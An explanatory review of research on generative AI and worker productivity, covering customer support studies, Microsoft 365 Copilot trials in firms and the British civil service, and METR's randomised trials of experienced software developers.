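In the American company, this may be because the tool passed on the best agents' methods. After the rollout, the weaker agents' messages became more like those of the stronger agents. The best agents had little to learn from suggestions modelled on their own work, and the quality of their chats declined slightly. The top agents at Alibaba lost more. When they used the assistant, they spent about 27% more time away from each chat, dealing with other customers, and they replied more slowly. In the writing experiment, the best writers had less room to improve their grades, but they still saved about ten minutes.

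In other experiments, weaker performers gained less or lost. Cruces and colleagues cite a trial in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI assistant. Average revenue and profits did not change, because stronger businesses gained while weaker ones did worse. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model helped on average, but the gains depended on how well people could question it and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Those least able to question and check it gained little or did worse.

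A likely explanation is that the support tool left users less to decide. It suggested replies without users having to ask for them, whereas an entrepreneur, like anyone who opens ChatGPT at work, has to choose what to ask and which advice to follow.

Experience may also affect what people learn from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. AI improved the documents they drafted with it, but on a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, though more of them scored either well or badly.

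### From one task to a working week

Support agents spend most of their day on chats, so a 15% gain on chats is close to a 15% gain for the whole job. Most people who use a chat assistant do many different things in a week. Suppose a marketer spends 10% of her week on the kind of writing Noy and Zhang tested, and ChatGPT cuts that time by 40%. She would save 4% of her week, or 1.6 hours out of 40. Even if the writing took no time, she would save only 10%. Lijo compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

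By the same arithmetic, the large savings in experiments are consistent with the smaller savings in surveys. If AI saves 40% of the time spent on the tasks it suits, those tasks need to fill only about 14% of a user's week to produce the 5.5% saving that American users report.

The 40% time saving is probably too high for everyday work. Noy and Zhang chose tasks that needed clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which they describe as ChatGPT's main strengths. Participants did not need to know a particular company or get every fact right, and they could describe the whole task in a short prompt. In MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy said the time savings would be smaller in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write the prompts.

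Researchers also favour work whose results they can count or grade. Support centres record how many problems each agent solves, but nobody keeps a similar count for a manager settling a dispute between two departments. Work that is easy to count tends to be repetitive, so there are plenty of past examples for training a model. The experiments may therefore over-represent work where AI helps most.

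The support tool was also built for one job. It was trained on thousands of the company's own chats, and it offered no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. Someone using a general chatbot has to notice that a task suits it, supply the background and judge the answer. The chatbot will usually answer even when it shouldn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their result to other occupations or AI systems. When 66 firms tried Microsoft 365 Copilot across ordinary office work, staff spent less time on email but as much time in meetings as before.

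### Better evidence and better models

The large gains are real for the people and tasks studied, though they may not apply to most users. The randomised experiments avoided selection effects and did not depend on users guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. The American support study was not fully randomised, but it followed paid work over many months, and its findings held up under several checks.

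The tools have also improved a lot since 2023, so the consulting task that GPT-4 failed is a poor guide to what current models get wrong. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% when each part of an answer earned separate credit. Scores were much lower when an answer had to meet every requirement. *EverydayBench* (November 2026), a test of everyday digital work, counted how often models failed to look into something the user needed. GPT-6 Sol lost marks for this 11.8 times per 100 graded parts of the work, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol 7.3 times.

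Better models matter most if people can use them for more kinds of work. If the marketer could use AI for 30% of her week instead of 10%, and still saved 40% of the time on that work, she would save 12% of the week instead of 4%. Doing the same writing faster adds less, partly because someone still has to read the result. OpenAI said leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. But when the GDPval researchers counted the time an expert needs to review each answer and redo the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, saving 11% to 28% of the time. Lijo calculates that if experts kept reviewing every answer as they did in that test, even a model that never failed would make the work at most 3.6 times as fast. That speedup would save the marketer 7.2% of her week if she still used AI for only 10% of it.

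## Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 firms: less email, the same meetings

A randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot followed people through their ordinary working weeks, rather than testing them on one task that could be counted or graded. Few office workers spend their days on a single task of that kind. Copilot can summarise email threads and draft replies in Outlook, draft text in Word, and, in Teams, transcribe video meetings and answer questions about what people said.

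In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, the economists Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe, Nicole Immorlica and Christopher Stanton report on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 Copilot licences at the time. To join the trial, a firm had to allocate at least 50 licences by lottery and recruit at least two workers for each one. The winners could use Copilot however they liked, or not at all. Firms agreed to keep the two groups unchanged for six months, though five dropped out early.

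The firms chose who entered the lottery, so the participants were not a cross-section of office staff. All of them relied heavily on Microsoft's programs, and job titles from some firms suggest that most were early- and mid-career analysts, project managers and similar staff. People who lost the lottery could still use ChatGPT, and some got Copilot anyway. The trial therefore measures what a Copilot licence added to the AI that people could already use, which is probably less than the effect of having AI at all.

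Over 90% of the people offered Copilot tried it at least once, but the average person used it in 41% of weeks, and only 1.6% used it every week. Weekly use peaked at 55% when the licences arrived and settled at about 37% in the last two months.

Staff offered Copilot used it in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm accounted for about 26% of the variation in how often people used Copilot, compared with less than 5% for industry and 12% for the worker's earlier habits in Outlook, Teams and Word. The researchers could not observe what the firms did differently, but some may have trained or encouraged their staff more.

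### How software logs record time

The researchers used logs that Microsoft's programs create automatically, instead of asking people to estimate how much time they had saved. The logs record when a person opens an email, joins a scheduled meeting or edits a document, but not what the email or document contains. They also cover several months before the licences arrived, so the researchers could compare how each group's habits changed.

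The May 2025 version of the paper estimates hours from these records by grouping emails into sessions. A session starts when someone opens an email and continues as long as they read another within 15 minutes. All the time between those emails counts as email time, including time spent writing replies or doing other work. By this measure, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial. They opened about 158 emails a week, so this is 4.4 minutes per email.

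The 15-minute rule can exaggerate a change. Suppose a project manager glances at a new email for 30 seconds every ten minutes from nine to eleven. The logs show two hours of email. If Copilot's summaries let her check every 20 minutes instead, each glance becomes its own session, and the logs show less than five minutes. She has saved only about three minutes of reading. She may also concentrate better with fewer interruptions, but she hasn't gained two free hours.

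*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on the same experiment, measured only time spent reading email and found that users saved about half an hour a week. Results for single firms in Microsoft's *3 Key Insights from Real-World Research on AI Usage*, which appear to come from the same trial, show how much narrower that measure is. Staff with Copilot at a consumer goods company spent 50 minutes less a week reading email, a fall of 31%. This implies that they had been reading email for only about 2.7 hours a week.

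### Two hours less email among users

In the latest version of the main paper (November 2025), people offered Copilot spent 1.4 fewer hours a week on email than the comparison group (12% less). Those who used it spent two fewer hours (17% less). They still answered as many email conversations as before. Work outside regular hours fell by about 15 minutes a week (9%).

The researchers also checked whether close colleagues lost time as a result, for instance by dealing with careless AI-written messages, and found no sign of it. This suggests that colleagues' lost time did not cancel the users' savings, although the logs may not capture all such losses.

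Three versions of the paper came out in 2025, and people still quote figures from all of them. The estimate for users changed much more than the estimate for everyone offered a licence.

| Version | Who counts as a user | Weekly email time saved, all those offered Copilot | Weekly email time saved, users |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Workers who used the tool | 1.4 hours | 3 hours (25%) |
| May 2025 | Workers who used it in at least half of the weeks | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours (31%) |
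| November 2025 | The 80% of those offered it who used it | 1.4 hours (12%) | 2 hours (17%) |

The results differ mainly because the versions counted different people as users, and less because the sample grew from the roughly 6,000 workers in the April version, whose abstract is still on Microsoft's page for the paper. Changing who counted as a user changed the difference in use between the two groups, which the researchers divided by. In the May version, 1.29 ÷ 3.56 is 0.36, so winning the lottery made people 36 percentage points more likely to be regular users. In the November version, 1.4 ÷ 2 is 0.7, or 70 percentage points. Since 80% of the people offered Copilot used it, about 10% of the comparison group must have used it too.

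The May figure of 3.6 hours was probably too high even for regular users. Dividing by the share of regular users attributes all the time saved to them, including any time saved by occasional users, such as someone who used Copilot in a third of the weeks. The November definition excludes far fewer occasional users, so it has less of this problem.

If an employer bought 100 licences, about 80 people would use Copilot. At two hours each, they would save about 160 hours of email time a week, compared with 200 if everyone used it. The saving from buying the licences would drop to about 140 hours if ten of the 100 would have found a way to get Copilot without the employer's help, as happened in the comparison group.

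Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, close to the 5.5% that American users of generative AI say they save and to the savings that British civil servants reported with the same product. Microsoft's *What Happens When You Give 20,000 People Copilot* equates the civil servants' savings to 1,130 years of work a year. The agreement makes the surveys seem only slightly more believable, because the trial's figure covers email alone and could include some of the time between messages.

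### Why meetings did not get shorter

People used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program, yet they spent as much time in meetings as before. Participants had averaged 5.2 hours a week in scheduled Teams meetings. Based on the standard errors in the May version, the effect of being offered Copilot was between a fall of about half a minute a week and a rise of about ten minutes, so a useful reduction in meeting time is very unlikely.

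The researchers considered two explanations. One is that Copilot made meetings more productive, so people held more of them. A team with an automatic record of every discussion might start to brainstorm or outline documents together instead of passing drafts around. Time saved in old meetings would then go into new ones, and the total would stay the same.

The researchers favour the other explanation, that some changes require coordination with colleagues. People can change how they handle their own email without asking permission, but someone who wants to halve the length of the weekly project meeting has to persuade everyone else who attends, and most of those people did not have Copilot. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence. Taking charge of more documents, or agreeing that a team should produce more of them, also requires other people to change what they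 expect.

Several details fit the coordination explanation. Time in recurring meetings stayed the same, which suggests that people weren't replacing old meetings with new kinds. Large meetings became slightly more common, mainly in the first month, when many firms were holding Copilot training sessions. The offer of Copilot did make participants half a percentage point more likely to arrive late or leave early, which one person can decide to do alone. Before the trial, they had done so at 31% of meetings.

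The explanation also predicts that a firm giving out licences one by one will gain little beyond the savings people can make alone. For example, a team of eight might be able to halve its weekly hour-long meeting, but only if all eight had Copilot to prepare and catch up with. Giving that team eight licences would save four hours of meeting time a week, while spreading them across eight such teams would save none. Either way, the eight users would save 11.2 hours a week on email, at 1.4 hours each.

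The trial offers only a weak test of that prediction. In the May version, the researchers checked whether participants changed their meetings more when an above-average share of their close colleagues had Copilot. They should have if coordination were the obstacle, but they did not. Even in this group, though, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average, so a typical meeting still included people without it. The researchers conclude that changes across a whole firm may matter more than a few extra licences in a team. Their data cannot rule out the simpler possibility that summaries and transcripts are useful but do little to shorten a conversation.

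Microsoft has also publicised a 16% fall in meeting time at one consulting firm. In a trial of 66 firms, some will show large falls by chance or for local reasons, and others will show increases. The Decoder's *AI boosts workplace productivity, but effects vary by role* describes this mix in Microsoft's earlier results. The average across all the firms is a better guide to what another firm should expect.

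### Documents are harder to judge

The effect on documents is less certain, because only about a third of the participants used Word enough for the researchers to include them. In the May version, these workers averaged 0.76 completed documents a week as the main editor before the trial. Being offered Copilot increased this by an estimated 4%, with an uncertainty range from a 2% fall to a 10% rise. The November version also found no change in the number of documents, though a modest increase could have gone undetected.

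Early results from the trial sounded more impressive, with The Decoder reporting that people with Copilot created and edited 10% more documents. That count covered any file a person worked on, including Excel and PowerPoint files, whereas the later paper counted finished Word documents for which the person had done most of the editing. Copilot may lead people to open and edit more files without finishing more of their own.

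Documents with several authors were an exception to the general pattern. In the May version, regular users finished them about three days sooner than the usual 12 days, while documents with a single author took as long as before. The researchers suggest that regular users kept up with everybody else's edits through Copilot, without asking colleagues to work differently. That would fit the coordination explanation, which the result otherwise seems to contradict because shared documents depend on colleagues. The three days are calendar time between a document's first edit and its near-completion, not days of paid work.

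### What the saved time was worth

The researchers cannot say whether anyone became more productive, and they acknowledge that studying so many kinds of worker meant giving up a clear measure of productivity. Logs show that a person spent less time on email, but not whether she used that time for other work.

The paper reports that users gained about 1.5 hours a week of extended work time, but this may not show that they put the saved time to good use. The May version defines a similar measure, "concentration time", as any stretch of at least 30 minutes in a person's normal working day without activity in Outlook, which would include a long lunch. When someone spends less time on email, the measure tends to rise whatever she does instead.

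The logs also did not show the time going into other activities. Participants did not answer more emails, attend more meetings or complete noticeably more documents. They may have spent longer on spreadsheets, analysis or talking to customers, or improved the same documents. They worked less outside regular hours, which suggests that they took at least a little of the benefit as free time. For salaried staff, that free time does not raise output per paid hour. Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), a blog post about the trial, points out that gains people take as saved time are hard to see or value.

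Microsoft had an interest in the result because it makes Copilot. Its marketing team recruited the firms, and it employed three of the four researchers at the time. According to a disclosure in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Microsoft reviewed the paper only for privacy, and the researchers had full control over the findings. The findings do not look like advertising. The paper reports no reduction in meetings, where people used Copilot most, and the November version replaced a 31% saving with a 17% one. The choice of firms is a more serious concern, because they had volunteered to be early customers. Firms less interested in AI might have used Copilot even less.

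### Later versions of Copilot and the arrival of agents

The trial ended in October 2024, during the product's first year. Copilot's Excel and PowerPoint features got little use, and hardly any firm had worked out how to reorganise its work around AI. By July 2026, Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) was describing a new kind of product, an agent that plans a task, carries it out, tests the result and corrects its own mistakes.

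Later evidence on Copilot lacks a randomly chosen comparison group, so it does not show whether such improvements have changed the trial's result. Microsoft relies on usage logs and customers' examples. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) studied a large German research organisation that gave 550 employees licences in May 2024, before the trial had finished. The organisation's institutes nominated the employees, and the researchers surveyed only licence holders, asking what benefits they perceived.

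Microsoft (2026) concludes in its Work Trend Index that most organisations are failing to keep up with what their employees can now do. The report is based partly on a survey of 20,000 workers in ten countries who use AI. Its conclusion is consistent with the coordination explanation, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in it because it sells AI to organisations. A survey of people who already use AI also cannot measure how much output their employers are missing.

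Agents could save individuals much more time, since a person may now hand over a whole analysis where Copilot once offered a summary. But if coordination was the obstacle in 2024, better tools alone will not remove it. Even if an agent writes a project plan, the people who carry it out still have to agree to it. The most direct test would be to give Copilot or an agent to everyone in some randomly chosen teams and nobody in others, then see whether their meetings change.

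## Copilot in the British civil service: two evaluations, two conclusions

As the 66-firm trial ended, the British government was starting a much larger trial of the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Twelve government organisations shared 20,000 licences from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) put the average saving at 26 minutes a day. One of the twelve, the Department for Business and Trade, also studied its own 1,000 licences. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), also found time savings, but no evidence that they had improved productivity.

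Staff in both studies reported saving about the same amount of time. Their conclusions differ on the value of that time, which neither study measured.

### How 26 minutes a day became two weeks a year

Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 licence holders answered a survey from the Government Digital Service, the government's central technology team. They estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from bands between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". Analysts took the midpoint of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes and averaged the results. About 17% of respondents noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving more than half an hour a day.

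Saving 26 minutes a day over 230 working days adds up to almost 100 hours, or about 13 working days. *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, a UK government press release from June 2025, called this "nearly 2 working weeks", apparently because someone divided 13 by seven rather than five. Thirteen working days is more than two and a half working weeks, so the headline understated the time participants reported saving.

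A more serious problem is that the government applied the average to all 20,000 licence holders to get 1,130 years of work, even though the people who answered the survey used Copilot more than the rest did. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas usage logs show that about 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. If that 20% saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average falls to about 21 minutes.

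Even an estimate of 21 minutes may be too high. At the Department for Business and Trade, the average licence holder took 72 actions with Copilot in 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, saving 26 minutes a day would require each action to save about 23 minutes. Copilot might save that much on drafting a document, but rarely on summarising an email.

The survey question could also lead someone who uses Copilot three days a week to report the time it saves on those days. Multiplying that answer by a full working year would exaggerate the total. Counting the top band as 60 minutes has the opposite effect, because some people may have saved two hours.

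The survey had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not tell how people spent the time they saved. The press release nonetheless promised "a significant productivity boost". The technology secretary called the methodology "robust" in a statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025). Microsoft cited the trial as a sign that AI can deliver "measurable ROI", or return on investment, although the survey had not measured what staff produced. As late as December 2025, Narayan, a technology minister, repeated the 26-minute figure in a parliamentary answer (*Public Sector*, 2025).

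### What the trade department's diaries recorded

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024 it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, listing each task they did with Copilot. It received 312 diaries, and 300 people agreed to let it analyse theirs.

Volunteers wrote 82% of those 300 diaries, so roughly 35% of the volunteers took part, compared with 18% of the randomly chosen staff. The evaluators treated the diaries as representative, partly because the two groups were about equally satisfied with Copilot. But they could only compare people who had replied, and someone who had given up on Copilot had little reason to fill in a diary about it.

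For each task, staff recorded how long it took and guessed how long it would have taken without Copilot. They also reported whether they had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task at all without it, both of which matter for productivity.

If either answer was no, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose an official spends half an hour making an image with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. Her initial answers give a saving of an hour and a half, but if she would never have made the image without Copilot, the corrected figure is a loss of half an hour.

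| Task | Times recorded | Average hours saved, before corrections | Average hours saved, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0 |
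| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

Most of the fall in time saved on editing came from extra tasks. Removing unused results lowered the saving only from 1.7 hours to 1.6, and counting the extra tasks as losses then lowered it to 0.4. Staff were evidently using Copilot to edit documents they would otherwise have left alone. For images, the saving fell mainly because people did not use the results.

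The correction probably undervalues some of this extra work, because it assigns the result no value. A minister may be better off with a briefing that an official spent 20 more minutes polishing. The diaries do not separate that kind of work from making an illustration nobody needed.

Multiplying the corrected saving for each task by the number of times staff did it gives a total of about 610 hours, or two hours a week for each of the 300 people. That is roughly 25 minutes a day, almost exactly what the cross-government survey found. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two figures were calculated differently. Without the corrections, the diaries would imply a saving of nearly an hour a day. The cross-government survey made no such corrections, but it counted nobody as saving more than an hour.

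The evaluators also watched 11 people do short exercises, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot took under 13 minutes to summarise two reports, against almost 42 minutes for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. They wrote emails only 13 seconds faster. They took four and a half minutes longer to analyse data in Excel and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for the others. They made a PowerPoint slide nearly eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy, while those made without Copilot scored 5.

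With two or three people in each group, one person who is good at Excel could change the result. The evaluators concluded that the exercises and diaries showed similar trends, so biased self-reports probably had little effect. Results from 11 people are weak evidence for that, especially when the diaries recorded a saving on data analysis and the exercise found the opposite.

### Why satisfied users may not be more productive

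In the department's diaries, 72% of respondents said they were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% said they were dissatisfied, though 19% did not answer. Users in the cross-government survey gave it an average of 7.7 out of 10, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. Many people liked Copilot but did not use it much. About 64% of the department's licence holders used it in a typical week, and 30% on a typical working day.

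Staff were often satisfied with Copilot even on tasks where it lost them time. They were satisfied with at least 74% of image generation tasks, although the corrected figures show an average loss of half an hour. They were also satisfied with 57% of scheduling tasks, which lost even more time. Both percentages come from small numbers of cases, but staff may have enjoyed making images even when their work did not require them.

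Copilot can also make work easier without making it faster. An official with a hearing disability told interviewers that meetings had required constant, tiring concentration, and that Copilot let them quickly recall what they had missed. Another with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". Neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend it. An employer might reasonably buy licences for these reasons alone, even if staff don't get more work done.

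Users also judge a tool by its benefits to them rather than its cost to the department. The department's report did not cover value for money. In September 2025, Thomas and Woolgar (2025) wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that work on value for money was continuing.

### No evidence of a gain is not evidence of no gain

The department had no measure of output, such as the number of briefings staff completed, and no data from before the trial. Its evidence on productivity came mainly from interviews. Some licence holders said they had spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others had used it for training or a lunchtime walk. Six colleagues without licences said they had not seen licence holders become more productive.

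Those six people could easily have missed a real gain. Saving 25 minutes a day frees about 5.6% of a 7.5-hour day. If half of that time went into extra work, output would rise by about 3%, so an official would finish 103 briefings a year instead of 100. Colleagues would probably have noticed a doubling, so the interviews are slight evidence against a very large effect.

Even a study that counted briefings would have needed many more people. If the standard deviation of output between workers is 30% of the average, a common rule of thumb says that a randomised trial needs about 16 × (30 ÷ 3)², or 1,600, people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% gain. The department had only 1,000 licences. The cross-government trial had 20,000, which would have been more than enough if the organisers had assigned them at random in offices where output could be counted.

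The evaluators acknowledged most of this, writing that productivity "was not a key aim" and that they had collected limited data on it. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) nevertheless used the words "no productivity improvement" in its headline, though the article quoted the finding correctly. The department's result is a good reason to doubt the government's claim of a productivity boost, but it does not show that Copilot achieved nothing.

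### Later evaluations with comparison groups

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tried to fix one of these weaknesses by also surveying staff without licences. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 licence holders with 2,535 other staff in early 2025. The researchers chose their statistical tests in advance and adjusted for differences in grade, job, age and interest in AI.

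They reported that Copilot saved users an average of 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks". This is the average of separate estimates for each task, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 26-minute figure. The estimates ranged from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and they add up to 155 minutes, a third of the working day. Users claimed far less, with only 30% saying Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The comparison probably reflects other differences between the two groups, in their work or in how they answered the survey.

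The estimate also depends heavily on whether the researchers adjust for interest in AI. It rose from 11 to 19 minutes per task when they added this to their adjustments for grade, job and personal characteristics. The two groups differed most in their interest in AI, because licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. Staff had to recall how interested they had been before the trial, and the researchers warn that months of using Copilot may have affected their memories.

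Some people in the comparison group may also have used AI. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants in which 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools that their department had not supplied.

Licence holders at the Department for Work and Pensions were more satisfied with their jobs than the comparison group, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after adjustments, and rated the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher. Among those who said they had saved time, 89% said they had spent some of it on other work. That could mean more work got done, but the researchers had no records of what anyone produced.

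Another government body did measure output, though not in the civil service. In the AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work*, researchers gave 500 people recruited online one of four short work tasks each and randomly chose who could use an AI model released in early 2025. Those with AI scored 25% higher on average, with no clear difference in the time they took. The benefit varied by task, with no clear improvement on the most open-ended one, which involved planning and setting priorities. The pilot was too small to give precise estimates.

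In early 2026 Clifton-Brown, the MP who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, complained that the government's digital plan was "short on detail" about how and when the expected gains would arrive.

*From Redbox to Assist* (2026), by the Department for Business and Trade, reports that the department had meanwhile begun to replace the blank chat window in its in-house assistant with tools for particular jobs. One checks documents so that fewer come back for correction. The department could count how many come back with and without the tool, which would be better evidence of a benefit than asking staff how many minutes it saved them.

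## Software developers: when feeling faster and being faster differ

The time savings in the surveys and the civil service diaries are the workers' own guesses. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, checked such guesses in a randomised trial of software developers. The developers believed AI had cut their time per task by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%.

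Earlier experiments with programmers had found gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on one complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. But a task set for every participant usually requires little knowledge of an existing program, and most programmers spend their days changing existing programs. Other studies counted the lines of code or the number of changes that developers submitted in their ordinary work. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, such as when a developer splits one change into three.

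### How METR ran the trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

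Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because developers listed the tasks first, AI could not influence what they chose to work on. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

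On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers logged their own working time and usually recorded their screens. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the predictions, beliefs and measurements work out as follows.

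| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' own forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The uncertainty interval around the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown may have been very small. The 20% saving that the developers believed they had made is far outside that interval.

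The raw averages showed a larger slowdown, of 34%. By chance, the tasks assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

### Why the developers misjudged their speed

The developers were good at judging time in other ways. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The measured result also relies on times they reported themselves for each task. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they could only imagine because they did each task just once.

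The screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said that working with AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that the developers had accepted slower work because it was easier. Someone who watches AI write 50 lines in a few seconds may forget the 15 minutes spent correcting them.

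Developers' mistaken belief that AI was speeding them up probably caused part of the slowdown. They were free not to use it, so anyone who could tell when it was slowing them down could have stopped. The researchers list over-optimism among five likely causes. The others are the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unwritten conventions that the AI had no access to, and unreliable suggestions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

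Inexperience with Cursor is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

When METR reviewed the evidence in May 2026, it knew of no other study that had compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. The 40-point error therefore comes from 16 people in one unusual setting, and subtracting it from every survey would be a mistake. For instance, the savings that American users report are close to those in the Copilot trial's software logs. But the reported savings are only 5.5% of working time, so if users overestimated by six points, they would be reporting a gain when they had actually lost time.

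### A result about the tools of early 2025

Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing the slowdown to all programming with AI, though it is sometimes quoted that way. They thought that AI could well speed up people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. At the time of the study, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already often write the core of a solution on their own, though they tended to leave out tests and documentation. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

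METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the estimates in February.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
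| The ten who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| The 47 newcomers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates point to a gain, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR called the data an unreliable signal and only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. It still thought, based on conversations with participants, that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

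### How adoption destroyed the comparison group

METR's experiment requires developers to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 a growing number refused to do so. Those who refused were probably the ones who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

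Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and that AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps two of the four tasks that suit AI out of the experiment, AI cuts the remaining work from 80 hours to 70, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%. If the developer keeps out all four, the measured saving falls to zero.

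Some participants also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and logs an hour for each task, the records show three hours of work instead of one.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real gain for these developers, but one bias could inflate them. People who have relied on an agent for a year may be out of practice, and so slower without it than they were before they adopted it. Comparing their days with and without AI would then exaggerate the gain from adopting it.

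The same thing can happen in any occupation. Once a tool is common, people who still work without it make a poor comparison group, because they may dislike it or have jobs it doesn't suit. People assigned to go without it may use it anyway, as about a tenth of the comparison group did in the Copilot trial. A clean comparison is easiest while a tool is still spreading, as at the American support company, where some agents were waiting for training, but it measures an early version of the tool. As a result, the most reliable evidence is usually about software that people have stopped using.

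METR is considering several ways around this. It could pay more for a shorter, more intensive experiment, or return to giving everyone the same set tasks, which would be artificial in the way the older studies were. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer would volunteer, and the estimates would be less precise.

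### What technical workers said in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked separately how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

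People can honestly report a large gain in speed and a much smaller gain, or even a loss, in value. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with an agent building an interactive chart that would have taken six hours by hand. She has done that task six times as fast, but if the chart is worth no more to her project than half an hour of her usual work, she has still lost half an hour. METR expected speed to overstate value because people shift towards tasks that AI has made quicker, as officials in the British trade department did with extra editing.

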